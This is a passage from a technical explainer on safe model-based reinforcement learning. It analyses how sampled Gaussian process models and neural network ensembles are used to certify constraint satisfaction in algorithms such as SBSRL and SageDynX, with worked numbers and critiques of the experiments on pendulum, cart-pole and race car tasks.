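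The margins are larger than those for a single plan. For the pendulum values above, $\xi_{10}$ is 0.18, ten times the radius of the ball around the tenth state in the reachable set. Most of the difference comes from the second term of $c_i$, which is needed because $L$ is a bound for the true dynamics only. If every sampled model satisfies the same bound, this term disappears and $\xi_{10}$ falls to 0.018.

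If the first planning problem has a solution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all later ones do too and the system never violates its constraints. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* also proves that the long-run average of the control cost that the plans minimise exceeds the cost of resting at the target by at most the sum of a term proportional to $\bar w$ and a term proportional to $\zeta$.

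The pendulum experiment tests the whole procedure in simulation with 70 sampled models. The pendulum starts about one radian from upright and swings towards it at 2.3 radians per second, under a limit on its angular speed. The controller brought it upright and kept it there without violating any constraint, but a single run can't confirm a safety probability of 99.9 per cent. The theorem also assumes plans that satisfy all the constraints, and the controller's plans may not have, because it ran only one iteration of its optimiser per step. Each iteration took about 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, seven times the 15 milliseconds between steps, so this setup would be too slow for a real pendulum.

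### New draws from the posterior

The controller can draw new models from the posterior at the start of each episode instead of keeping the old ones. But each new set might fail to cover the true dynamics, so the failure probabilities add up over the episodes.

Vignola and colleagues therefore propose a failure probability that shrinks from one episode to the next:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 (n+1)^2}, \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

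Because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, these probabilities add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many episodes. With $\delta=0.05$, the failure probability is 0.03 for the first episode and 0.000003 for the hundredth. The number of draws depends on this probability only through its logarithm, so if the chance that a single draw is close stayed the same, the hundredth episode would need only 3.6 times as many draws as the first.

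But that chance changes with the data, so the controller can't compute the number of draws for an episode until it has the data from earlier episodes. The computable bound can also get worse as noisy data accumulate. The analysis becomes more complicated because the models of different episodes are no longer related. In simulations with 30 samples, new posterior draws gave about the same reward as clipped prior draws.

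### Collecting informative data

SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, combines truncation with a rule that makes the controller explore. In each episode it runs the policy

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi,\mu_n) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi, f^m_n) \le d-\Delta_\zeta \;\text{ for all } m, \quad J_{s_n}(\pi,\mu_n) \ge d^n_\sigma .$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward, and $J_{s_n}$ is the expected total of the epistemic uncertainty $s_n(z)=\|\sigma_n(z)\|$ along the trajectory. The controller predicts both with the posterior mean $\mu_n$, since an error in either prediction can reduce reward but not safety. After the episode, it adds the data, updates the band, and clips the models and solves the problem again.

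The last constraint requires a minimum level of uncertainty along the trajectory. Without it, the controller might never discover a better policy. Suppose the car has only passed the tyres on the left, and the mean model wrongly predicts a low reward on the right. A controller that only maximises predicted reward would stay on the left and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

Other algorithms add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and the user has to tune its weight. If the bonus is too large, the controller keeps exploring regions that don't matter for the task. A minimum on how informative the policy must be has no effect when the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it.

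The loop ends when no policy satisfies all the constraints. The controller then solves the problem once more without the uncertainty constraint and returns the result as its final policy.

### Why the loop ends

As long as the confidence bands contain the true dynamics, the loop can end only when no safe policy offers enough uncertainty. It can't end for lack of a safe policy, because the initial safe policy passes the tightened test on any samples inside the initial band around the prior mean, and later clipping keeps the samples inside that band.

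This must happen eventually. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty at its input and at similar inputs. The sum of the squared uncertainties that the system encounters over $n$ episodes is therefore at most a constant times the maximum information gain $\gamma_{nT}$, and the sum of the uncertainties is at most a constant times $\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{nT}}$. But the constraint requires a minimum uncertainty in every episode, so the sum of the uncertainties must grow almost in proportion to $n$. For kernels whose information gain grows slowly enough, the upper bound falls below this required sum after finitely many episodes.

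Vignola and colleagues set the minimum to

$$d^n_\sigma = \frac{\eta\,\sigma_w}{2\,G_{\max} T \beta_n},$$

where $\eta$ is the loss of reward that the user is willing to accept and $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or cost in one step. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the loop then ends by the first episode $n$ that satisfies $n \ge C\,\gamma_{nT}^3/\eta^2$. Halving the accepted loss roughly quadruples this number. The constant $C$ also grows with about the sixth power of the episode length.

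In practice, the bound is far too large to be useful. For episodes of 50 steps, with noise of 0.1, $G_{\max}=1$, $\beta_n=8$ and an accepted loss of 1 (2 per cent of the largest possible reward), the minimum is 0.000125 for the whole episode, or 0.0000025 per step. To reduce the uncertainty of one coordinate at a single input to that level, the controller would need about 1.6 billion measurements there. Vignola and colleagues instead tune the minimum by experiment and keep it fixed across episodes. If they set it too high, the constraint soon becomes impossible to satisfy and the controller stops exploring. This can reduce the reward but, in theory, does not affect safety.

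### What near-optimal means

The optimality theorem states that the final policy earns at most $\eta$ less than the best policy in a comparison set. A policy $\pi$ belongs to this set if it meets two conditions:

- Its true cost return is at most $d-\xi$, where $\xi$ is any number larger than $\eta+\Delta_\zeta$. With a budget of 15, a margin of 1 and an accepted loss of 1, its cost return must be below 13.
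- A continuous path of policies connects it to one of the initial safe policies, and every policy on the path meets the same cost limit.

Suppose the initial policy passes the tyres on the left, and every gradual change from left to right includes policies that crash into them. The fastest route on the right is then outside the comparison set, even if it is safe. A controller that never runs an unsafe policy may have no way to learn that it is safe.

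The proof uses the fact that when the loop ends, uncertainty is low along the trajectories of every policy that passes the safety test. For each of these policies, the cost return under any sampled model differs from the true one by at most $\eta$. Suppose some policy in the comparison set fails the test. The path from an initial safe policy to this one must contain two nearly identical policies, one that passes and one that fails. Uncertainty is almost as low for the one that fails, so its cost returns under the samples are also close to the true one. Since its true cost return is at most $d-\xi$, its cost return under every sample must be below $d-\Delta_\zeta$, which contradicts the assumption that it fails. The whole comparison set therefore passes, and the controller can choose the best policy in it, up to the error in the predicted rewards.

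This proof requires every sample to approach the true dynamics where data accumulate, and repeated truncation ensures this. Without it, the sample in which the car pulls to the right would keep ruling out the same good policies, however much data the controller collected.

The safety guarantee requires only the first clipping, to the initial band. The true dynamics already lie in that band by the norm bound, so without later clipping the guarantee would hold with probability $1-\delta$ instead of $1-2\delta$. The proof that the loop ends doesn't require later clipping either.

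### Learning without resets

SBSRL assumes that the system returns to a starting state after every episode. With a real car, someone usually has to put it back. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement and lets the system learn in one continuous run. Its constraints apply to every state, and it assumes bounded noise.

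Each plan must respect the constraints and end in a known safe set under every model that lies in all the confidence sets so far. Under at least one of these models, it must also pass through a state and action where the confidence band is at least $\tau_d$ wide.

The real system may never reach this uncertain state, because the model that leads there is probably wrong. But the controller still learns something. Call a measurement informative if the band at that input is at least $\tau_c$ wide. If the band were narrower than $\tau_c$ along the entire real path, the real and planned paths could differ by at most $(\tau_c+\bar w)(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})$ after $H$ steps. The real path would then pass close to the uncertain state, where the band can't be much narrower than $\tau_d$. With

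$$\tau_d = \tau_c + L_w(\tau_c+\bar w)\left(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}\right),$$

where $L_w$ limits how fast the width of the band changes from state to state, this is a contradiction. Every such plan therefore yields at least one informative measurement. The information gain limits how many of these there can be, so exploration ends after finitely many plans.

However, the remaining uncertainty can be considerable. With $\tau_c=0.01$, no noise, $L_w=1$, $L=1.1$ and 20 steps, $\tau_d$ is 0.58, so exploration can end while bands almost 0.58 wide remain in places the system could safely reach.

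The full algorithm, SageDynX, also pursues a reward. Every plan ends in the safe set, but the system rarely has to return to it, because the controller makes a new plan as soon as it has an informative measurement. SageDynX also avoids exploring regions that don't matter for the task. It stops exploring once the highest reward that any plausible model would allow is close to the reward that a safe plan is guaranteed to earn. SBSRL keeps exploring until no safe policy is informative, even one that earns very little.

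With probability at least $1-\delta$, SageDynX keeps the system safe at all times and finds a near-optimal policy, again only among connected policies that keep some distance from the constraints. The guarantee covers reward over one planning horizon, not an indefinitely long run. It also assumes that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within $\tau_c$ and that the controller can steer the system between any two states there.

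The proofs require plans that are safe for every model in the confidence set. In their experiments, Prajapat and colleagues approximate this by enforcing the constraints on a finite number of Gaussian process samples. In one task, a simulated drone follows a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and in the other, a simulated race car follows a reference path within its track. They measure performance by the accumulated difference in position from a controller that knows the dynamics exactly.

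Over ten random seeds, this difference was about a tenth as large for SageDynX as for either of two alternatives. One alternative used only the initial data. The other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting the task. Part of its disadvantage comes from the fixed length of this exploration phase, and a shorter one might have narrowed the gap. Computing one sequence of inputs for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, which Prajapat and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time control.

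## Drawing whole functions and enforcing the constraint on all of them

The safety proofs treat each sampled model as a complete function, with a value at every state and action. A program can't store a complete draw from a squared exponential or Matérn kernel, because no finite list of numbers describes it. Sampling only at grid points is also impractical for the race car, whose grid has a billion points. Drawing the values at $n$ points jointly requires factorising an $n \times n$ covariance matrix, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations.

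A simulation needs the function's values only at the pairs of states and actions it visits, and a 50-step episode visits 50 such pairs. But the program can't list these pairs in advance, because each state depends on the function's value at the previous pair.

### Conditioning on the sample's own values

Sequential conditioning draws each value at the moment the simulation needs it:

1. At the first state and action, the program draws a value from the normal distribution with the posterior mean and variance at that input.
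2. It adds this value to a data set that belongs to this sample alone, as an observation without noise.
3. It moves to the resulting state, recomputes the mean and variance from the enlarged data set, and draws the next value.

Suppose the car's sideways drift per step in a corner has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the program draws a drift of 10 centimetres to the left. If the simulated car later returns to the same state and action, the mean there, given that draw, is 10 centimetres to the left and the standard deviation is zero, so the sample repeats its earlier value. At a nearby input whose correlation with the first is 0.9, the mean is 9 centimetres to the left and the standard deviation is 4.4 centimetres.

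The resulting values have the same joint distribution as values looked up from a function drawn in full beforehand, because a joint probability is a product of conditional ones. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses this kind of simulation as the reference for judging approximations.

The computation required grows with the cube of the number of values, because each draw depends on all earlier ones. A single 50-step episode takes little compute. But a planner compares many policies, and a sample has to remain the same function under all of them. After 1,000 candidate policies, each sample would contain 50,000 values, and the covariance matrix for each state coordinate would have 2.5 billion entries.

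### Functions built from cosines

An approximate draw can avoid this growth. Random Fourier features replace the sampled function with a weighted sum of $\ell$ cosines. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs and has $k(z,z)=1$, the draw is

$$\tilde f(z) = \mu(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} w_i \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\ell}}\,\cos(\theta_i^\top z + \tau_i).$$

The program draws the frequencies $\theta_i$ from a distribution that follows from the kernel, the phases $\tau_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and the weights $w_i$ from a standard normal distribution (*Gaussian Process Sampling and Optimization with Approximate Upper and Lower Bounds*, 2021). These draws fix the function at every input. Each evaluation takes $\ell$ cosines, however many evaluations came before, so the computation for a simulation grows only in proportion to its length. In Hewing and colleagues' one-dimensional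 examples, ten basis functions gave almost the same distribution of trajectories as exact sampling, but they expect complex applications to need hundreds or a few thousand.

This formula gives draws from the prior. Fitting the weights to the data could give posterior draws, but 200 cosines have only 200 weights, which 200 exact measurements would normally determine completely. Every draw would then be the same function, even far from the data, where the uncertainty should still be large. This failure is called variance starvation.

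The pathwise construction in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) avoids it. It keeps the cosines for the prior draw and then corrects that draw wherever it disagrees with the data:

$$\tilde f_{\text{post}}(z) = \tilde f(z) + k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\left(y - \tilde f(Z) - \epsilon\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is simulated measurement noise. The formula is an instance of Matheron's rule, which, according to *Bayesian Optimization with High-Dimensional Outputs* (2021), geostatisticians have long used for prediction.

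The earlier regression example has a single observation 1 above the prior mean and a noise variance of 0.25. Suppose a prior draw lies 0.5 below the prior mean at the observed input, and the simulated noise is 0.1. The disagreement is then $1 + 0.5 - 0.1 = 1.4$, and the correction is $1.4/1.25 = 1.12$, which moves the draw to 0.62 above the prior mean. At an input whose kernel value with the observed one is 0.5, the correction is 0.56, and where the kernel value is 0 the draw doesn't change. Over many draws, the corrected values at the observed input have mean 0.8 and variance 0.2, which match the regression formulas.

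For each sample, the program solves one linear system after every update of the data. Each evaluation then takes one pass over the cosines and one over the data points. According to *Shallow and Deep Nonparametric Convolutions for Gaussian Processes* (2022), computation therefore grows linearly instead of cubically with the number of evaluated inputs.

Vignola and colleagues use the pathwise construction whenever they simulate whole functions. But their theorem assumes exact draws, so a strict application would also have to account for the error in the cosine approximation.

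### Drawing every transition independently

The planner in ActSafe's Gaussian process experiments draws each next state from the posterior without conditioning the posterior on its earlier draws. Vignola and colleagues call this kind of simulation TS1, a label from a 2018 paper by Kurtland Chua and colleagues. TS1 needs neither a growing data set nor cosines.

In the corner where the drift has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, TS1 may move the car 10 centimetres to the left on the first visit and 10 centimetres to the right on the second, even though the state and action are the same. The true dynamics are a function, so they give the same drift both times, apart from process noise. No single dynamics function could have produced this simulated trajectory.

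The safety proof therefore doesn't cover TS1. It compares the true cost return with the cost return under one close model, and a TS1 simulation doesn't come from one such model. A trajectory could still stay close to the truth by chance, but only if the draw at every step lands within the tolerance. If each draw has an even chance of doing so, all 50 draws land within it in about one of every $10^{15}$ episodes.

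TS1 also gets the spread of the simulated trajectories wrong, because it treats a persistent error as independent noise, the shortcut that Lew and colleagues warn against. Hewing and colleagues illustrate this with the system $x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + \theta + w_t$, where $\theta$ is an unknown constant. In the long run, $\theta$ shifts the state by $20\,\theta$, so uncertainty about $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ contributes a standard deviation of $20\,\sigma$ to the state. If the simulator redraws $\theta$ at every step, the contribution is only $3.2\,\sigma$. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) finds the same mistaken assumption of independence in earlier work on propagating uncertainty.

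In other systems, TS1 overstates the spread instead. In the toy system $x_{t+1} = -x_t + \theta$ from the first section, the state is back at 0 after 50 steps for any fixed $\theta$, but with independent draws its standard deviation reaches about $7\,\sigma$. Widening TS1's draws by a fixed factor therefore can't correct the error.

*Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) compares the alternatives on a pendulum whose dynamics are known only from 45 data points. The reference is a simulation of 200,000 sampled functions under the same 31 actions. A common method that linearises the dynamics and assumes independent errors predicts a range of states that is much too narrow, while the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues are much too wide. The region spanned by the trajectories of 20 sampled functions comes close to the reference. It tends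 to be slightly too small, because 20 draws rarely include the extremes, and it carries no guarantee without a ball around each trajectory.

### One plan, many trajectories

Once the program can simulate the samples, the planner has to find a single policy or action sequence that satisfies the constraint under all of them. Each candidate produces $M$ trajectories and $M$ constraints. The trajectories don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can compute them in parallel.

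Prajapat and colleagues solve the problem with sequential quadratic programming, which replaces a hard optimisation problem with a series of easier ones. Their simulated car has to overtake other vehicles, and it plans 16 steps ahead with 20 sampled models. The unknowns are 32 input values, which all models share, and 1,280 predicted state values, 64 for each model. Starting from a guess for all of these, the program repeats four steps:

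1. For each sampled model, it draws the function's values and slopes at the guessed states and inputs. A function and its derivatives are jointly Gaussian, so it can draw them together.
2. It replaces the dynamics and the constraints with linear approximations around the guess, and the objective with a quadratic one.
3. It solves this simpler problem and corrects the guess.
4. It adds the drawn values and slopes to each sample's own data, so that the next round continues with the same functions.

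This use of sequential conditioning is faster than an ordinary simulation because the program already has a guess for every state along the plan. It can draw all 16 values of a sample at once instead of computing each state from the one before. It also evaluates each function only at the successive guesses, so the sample's data set stays small.

The 20 predicted paths don't exactly follow their sampled functions until the corrections to the guess reach zero. A controller with a deadline usually stops earlier. One round takes about 21 milliseconds with five samples, 32 with 20 and 111 with 80, so 16 times as many samples take about five times as long. The overtaking demonstration uses 20 samples and two rounds, which take 64 milliseconds, slightly more than the 60 milliseconds between steps. The car overtook safely, but the plan it followed at each step was only approximately feasible.

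To keep the computing time constant, the controller also discards most of the drawn values after each time step. The functions can therefore change between steps, and a model close to the true dynamics may be missing from the next set. A guarantee based on one draw for the entire run would require the controller to keep all the drawn values. Prajapat and colleagues leave guarantees for the running controller to future work. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* later provided them for samples that stay fixed.

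### Penalties in place of constraints

In their Gaussian process experiments, Vignola and colleagues use a planner called iCEM, a version of the cross-entropy method. It tries many random action sequences, keeps the best ones and draws the next batch near them. Such a search needs a single score for each sequence, so they turn the constraints into penalties and maximise

$$J_r(\pi,\mu_n) - \lambda_c \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max\left(J_c(\pi,f^m_n) - d + \Delta_\zeta,\,0\right) - \lambda_\sigma \max\left(d^n_\sigma - J_{s_n}(\pi,\mu_n),\,0\right)$$

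with fixed weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_\sigma$.

A fixed penalty lowers the score of a sequence that violates a constraint but doesn't rule it out. Suppose one sequence satisfies every constraint and earns a reward of 20, while another earns 25 but exceeds the tightened budget by 0.3 under one sample. With $\lambda_c = 10$, the penalty is 3, so the unsafe sequence scores 22 and the planner chooses it. With $\lambda_c = 20$, the planner would choose the safe one. Vignola and colleagues mention that adjusting the weights during the optimisation would enforce the constraints more tightly but require more computation.

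The safety theorem covers only policies that satisfy all $M$ constraints. If the returned policy violates the constraint for the sample close to the true dynamics, the real system may exceed its budget. A simple safeguard is to check the $M$ cost returns after the search and run the known safe policy if any of them is too high. The planner has already computed these returns, so the check adds almost no computation.

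### The pendulum and the cart-pole

Vignola and colleagues test SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated swing-up tasks. In the first, the controller must swing a pendulum upright, and the cost is the angular speed, with a limit of 6. In the second, it must balance a pole on a moving cart, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 1.5. Only the cart-pole controller starts with previously recorded data. All experiments use 30 samples, as in ActSafe's experiments, so that both algorithms need about the same computation.

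Over five random seeds, SBSRL came close to the best achievable reward and stayed within the limit in every episode. A version that enforced the constraint only on the posterior mean violated it in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than two variants of ActSafe that only explored for the first three or five episodes.

However, these main experiments use TS1. Vignola and colleagues chose it because it is fast and because ActSafe's experiments also use it, which makes the comparison of the two exploration strategies fair. The clean safety record therefore comes from a simulator that the theory does not cover. A separate comparison keeps the planner and the 30 samples and varies only the sampling method. Prior paths are functions drawn once and clipped as data arrive, and posterior paths are functions drawn anew in each episode and then clipped. The table gives the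 reward in the last episode and the largest violation in any evaluation trajectory, as means and standard deviations over five seeds.

| | Pendulum reward | Pendulum violation | Cart-pole reward | Cart-pole violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior paths | −190.3 ± 1.1 | 0 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | 0 |
| Posterior paths | −195.6 ± 7.0 | 0 | −275.1 ± 1.1 | 0.025 ± 0.057 |
| TS1 | −185.5 ± 2.6 | 0 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | 0 |

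The violations with posterior paths must all come from one of the five runs, because otherwise the standard deviation could not be more than twice the mean. In that run, the worst trajectory exceeded the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13. The violations may be partly due to posterior paths being less cautious than prior paths clipped to the edges of a wide band, but the penalties or chance may also have contributed. The methods can't be ranked on a difference of one run with violations out of five compared with none out of five.

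On the pendulum, TS1 did at least as well as sampling whole functions, and on the cart-pole it did equally well. Holding each model fixed therefore brought no visible benefit in safety or reward in these two tasks.

### What 30 samples can certify

Suppose the controller had used exact whole functions and a solver that met every constraint. For 30 prior draws to include a close model with probability 95 per cent, each draw must be close with a probability of at least $1 - 0.05^{1/30} = 0.095$. By the sample-count formula, this holds if

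$$d_x\left(\tfrac12 B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\right) \le 2.35 .$$

The pendulum has two state coordinates, angle and angular speed, which leaves an allowance of 1.18 for each. If $B=1$, the norm bound uses 0.5 of that, so $\phi(\zeta)$ can be at most 0.68. The tolerance must then be wide enough that about half of all prior draws stay within it everywhere. With the same $B$, about 92 per cent of draws must stay within the tolerance for the cart-pole, which has four coordinates. For the race car, which has seven, the norm bound alone exceeds the allowance per coordinate, so no tolerance satisfies the formula.

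Tolerances this wide are useless. A normal variable stays within 1.7 standard deviations of its mean only about 92 per cent of the time, so the cart-pole tolerance must be at least 1.7 prior standard deviations, and more if the draw is to stay inside at every input. But $B=1$ already implies that the true dynamics are within one prior standard deviation of the prior mean, which is a tighter bound than the 30 draws would certify.

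For the pendulum, the tolerance must be at least 0.69 prior standard deviations. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, noise of 0.1, 50 steps and a largest step cost of 1, the safety margin would be about 2,400, although the total cost of an episode cannot exceed 50. Draws from a posterior based on precise data can do much better, as the pendulum task with 70 samples and a single unknown function showed. The calculation for 30 prior draws depends on the assumed $B$, but a $B$ small enough to make the margin usable would mean that the prior model was already nearly exact.

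SBSRL's main experiments therefore do not test the theorem, although they produced no violations. The simulator, the penalty solver and the number of samples all fall outside the theorem's conditions, so a violation would not have refuted it. Five runs per task also give little evidence about the practical algorithm, because a method that failed in 45 per cent of runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing all five without a violation. For $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem promises a failure rate of at most 10 per cent. Excluding a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence would have required 29 runs without a violation.

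The comparison with the mean model is more informative. The same kind of planner broke the limits in both tasks when it ignored the model's uncertainty, but stayed within them when it had to satisfy the constraint on 30 varied simulations. TS1 did this without any fixed functions, so the protection in these tasks probably came from the variety of the simulations, not from a sampled model close to the truth.

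## Neural network ensembles in place of Gaussian process samples

For the race car, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a deep ensemble of five neural networks, each trained separately on the same driving data. Each network is one possible model of the car's dynamics, and the controller enforces the cost constraint on all five. This lets the method run on a real machine, but there is no proof that meeting the constraint on the five networks ensures the real car meets it too.

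### Too many inputs for a Gaussian process

The car's actuators and the motion-capture system that tracks it both have delays, so the latest measurement alone doesn't determine what the car will do next. The controller therefore uses the five most recent states and actions. Each state has seven numbers and each action has two, which makes 45 inputs.

The controller also starts with 25,000 recorded transitions. Exact Gaussian process regression on them requires factorising a matrix with 625 million entries, which takes eight times as long if the data doubles. A neural network also takes longer to train on more data, but its prediction time doesn't depend on how much data it was trained on.

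The number of inputs is a more fundamental obstacle. Suppose that every input varies independently, with a standard deviation equal to the kernel's length-scale. With a squared exponential kernel, two randomly chosen points then have a typical kernel value of 0.14 for two inputs and about $3\times10^{-20}$ for 45. With 45 inputs, a measurement therefore gives almost no information about any other point. The race car's inputs overlap heavily from one step to the next, so its situation is less extreme, but the growth bounds for the sample count don't reflect this overlap. The calculation that gave 970,000 draws for nine inputs gives a number with more than 800 digits for 45.

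Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, add that common Gaussian process kernels assume smooth dynamics, which makes them a poor fit for robots that make contact with objects. For example, a car's speed changes abruptly when it hits a tyre, and a neural network can represent this jump more easily than a Gaussian process with one of these kernels.

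### From planning to worst-case cost

Chua and colleagues used ensembles to learn tasks quickly, without a safety constraint. Each of their networks predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a covariance $\Sigma_\theta$ for the next state, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\mu_\theta(z_i)-x_i'\right)^\top \Sigma_\theta(z_i)^{-1}\left(\mu_\theta(z_i)-x_i'\right) + \log\det\Sigma_\theta(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is a recorded state and action and $x_i'$ the state that followed. The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance. The second stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The variance therefore describes the process noise.

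To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Chua and colleagues train several networks, each on its own random resample of the data. Each resample contains about 63 per cent of the distinct transitions. The networks should agree where there are plenty of data, and their disagreement elsewhere is used as the measure of uncertainty. Five networks were enough in all of the experiments.

The planner simulates many trajectories in one of two ways. TS1 picks a network at random at every step. TS∞ keeps the same network for the whole trajectory, which corresponds to drawing a whole function from a Gaussian process. The planner maximises the average reward over all trajectories. On a simulated running robot, this method needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a dynamics model.

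Averaging the networks' predictions is a poor safety test. Suppose five networks predict cost returns of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 40 for a policy, and the budget is 15. The average is 12, so the policy passes even though one network predicts a serious crash.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) uses the largest cost instead. Its algorithm, LAMBDA, learns from camera images with a world model, a network that compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. LAMBDA draws several versions of the network's weights and simulates the same policy from the same starting state under each. It takes the largest estimated reward, to encourage exploration, and the largest estimated cost, for safety. Keeping the largest cost below the budget is the same as imposing the constraint on every sample.

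LAMBDA draws its samples from a normal distribution fitted to the network weights that a single training run passes through, which takes less memory and computation than training an ensemble of separate networks. It satisfied the constraints in all six tasks of a simulated robot benchmark. However, in the ActSafe paper, As and colleagues list LAMBDA among methods that do not ensure safety during learning. LAMBDA's worst-case formulation also assumes that the true dynamics are among the plausible models, and drawing samples does not establish this.

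### One constraint per network

The ensemble version of SBSRL builds on MBPO, a 2019 algorithm by Michael Janner and colleagues. MBPO trains a policy on a mixture of real and simulated experience, together with a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward from a given state and action. SBSRL adds a critic for cost and gives it the number $m$ of the dynamics network as an extra input, so that

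$$J_c(\pi,f^m) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(x,\pi(x),m)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the starting state $x$. One critic thus produces five cost estimates. A second critic of the same form estimates the uncertainty along the trajectory, which the exploration constraint needs.

The Gaussian process experiments used fixed penalties, which can leave an unsafe policy with the best score. The ensemble version uses an augmented Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty for as long as a violation persists. In LAMBDA's version of this method, each constraint has a weight $\lambda$, and after each step of the policy search the program replaces it with

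$$\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(J_c-d)\right),$$

where $\rho$ sets how fast the weight changes. While the constraint is active, the penalty is $\lambda(J_c-d)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(J_c-d)^2$.

Suppose one policy earns 20 and uses its budget exactly, while another earns 25 and exceeds the budget by 0.3. With $\lambda=10$ and $\rho=10$, the penalty for the second policy is 3.45, less than its extra reward of 5, so the search selects it. Each update adds 3 to the weight $\lambda$. After two updates the penalty is 5.25, more than the extra reward, and the search switches to the safe policy. The search can still stop before the weights converge, and the cost estimates come from a learned critic, which has errors too.

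After every episode, the program adds the new data and retrains the networks. In the Gaussian process version, clipping never moves a good sample away from the true dynamics as long as the confidence bands are valid. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, so a network that was close to the real car's dynamics in one episode may be further from them in the next.

### One tube per network

Ensembles can also enforce constraints on every state. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, use one as a filter between a learning policy and the machine. At each step, the filter changes the policy's proposed action as little as possible:

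1. Starting from the measured state, each network predicts a tube, which is a sequence of ellipsoids around its own predicted path. The ellipsoids are propagated much as in the method of Koller and colleagues, but each step adds only the uncertainty that the network itself predicts.
2. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that keeps every ellipsoid of every tube inside the allowed region and brings all the tubes into a terminal safe set. The plan includes feedback that steers the machine back towards the predicted path, which keeps the tubes narrow.
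3. If such a plan exists, the machine carries out its first action. If not, it continues with the last plan that passed.

The safety argument assumes that at every step the real state lies in at least one tube's ellipsoid. A different network may be right at each step, whereas the close-sample argument needs a single model that is right throughout. The real state may even lie between the tubes, because Gronauer and colleagues require the allowed region to be convex, so if all the tubes are inside it, everything between them is too. The race car's allowed region isn't convex, so two tubes can pass on either side of a tyre while the real car hits it.

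Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption of an accurate ensemble very strong, since a model can only be a good approximation where it has data. The width of each tube also depends on the network's predicted variance. Chua and colleagues warn that this variance is arbitrary for inputs unlike the training data, because the training objective does not constrain it there. The filter led to far fewer violations than comparable learning methods, and to none when it also had a rough prior model of the dynamics.

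### When all the networks are wrong

A Gaussian process sample has a known minimum probability of falling close to any function that the norm bound allows, but no theorem establishes such a minimum for a trained network. Vignola and colleagues call their ensemble version a heuristic that the Gaussian process theorems do not cover. The ensemble version therefore has no tolerance $\zeta$, no margin computed from $\zeta$ and no failure probability $\delta$.

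The networks may also make the same mistake, because they share an architecture and training data. If the car has only driven slowly, all five may have learned that it grips the floor well and predict the same grip at high speed. If the real car skids there, all five cost estimates are too low, and the policy passes every constraint.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the variance of a typical prediction error is common to all networks and 20 per cent is individual. The disagreement between networks reflects only the individual part, so an error estimate based on it would be less than half the real size ($\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$). Using a hundred networks would measure the disagreement more precisely, but the estimate would still be too small. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel is safer in this respect, because its standard deviation returns to the prior value far from the data.

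An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its error bounds contain the true value as often as stated. ActSafe's safety proof requires a calibrated model, and for neural networks As and colleagues suggest a separate recalibration step, which adjusts the stated uncertainty until it matches the errors on held-out data. If the held-out data come from the same slow driving, the estimate can still be far too small at high speed.

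Recent evidence on calibration is indirect. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, report that disagreement between networks gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. As support, they cite experiments in which their controller stayed within its budget even when random disturbances shifted actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the controller relied on a cautious fallback policy, so it could have stayed safe even if the networks were overconfident. A direct test would withhold a region of states from training and compare the networks' disagreement with their actual errors there.

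Even a well-calibrated ensemble of five networks would give limited protection. If the real car were interchangeable with the networks, as in the random-draw setting, a policy chosen in advance could still have up to a one-in-six chance of passing on all five and breaking the budget on the car. Optimising the policy against the networks can raise this probability, as can errors the networks share.

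### The race car experiment

Vignola and colleagues collected the 25,000 transitions with a policy that was safe but slow to succeed. Wendl and colleagues, who used the same set-up earlier, put this much data at roughly ten minutes of driving. The program trained the networks and critics on these data before the car began to learn online.

The car then drove 75 episodes, and the algorithm updated the networks after each one. The online phase ran with three random seeds. The program calculated the collision energy from the motion-capture measurements, assuming that the car stopped completely on impact. The budget for this energy was 15. A second version of the algorithm started from the same trained networks but constrained only the average of the five cost estimates.

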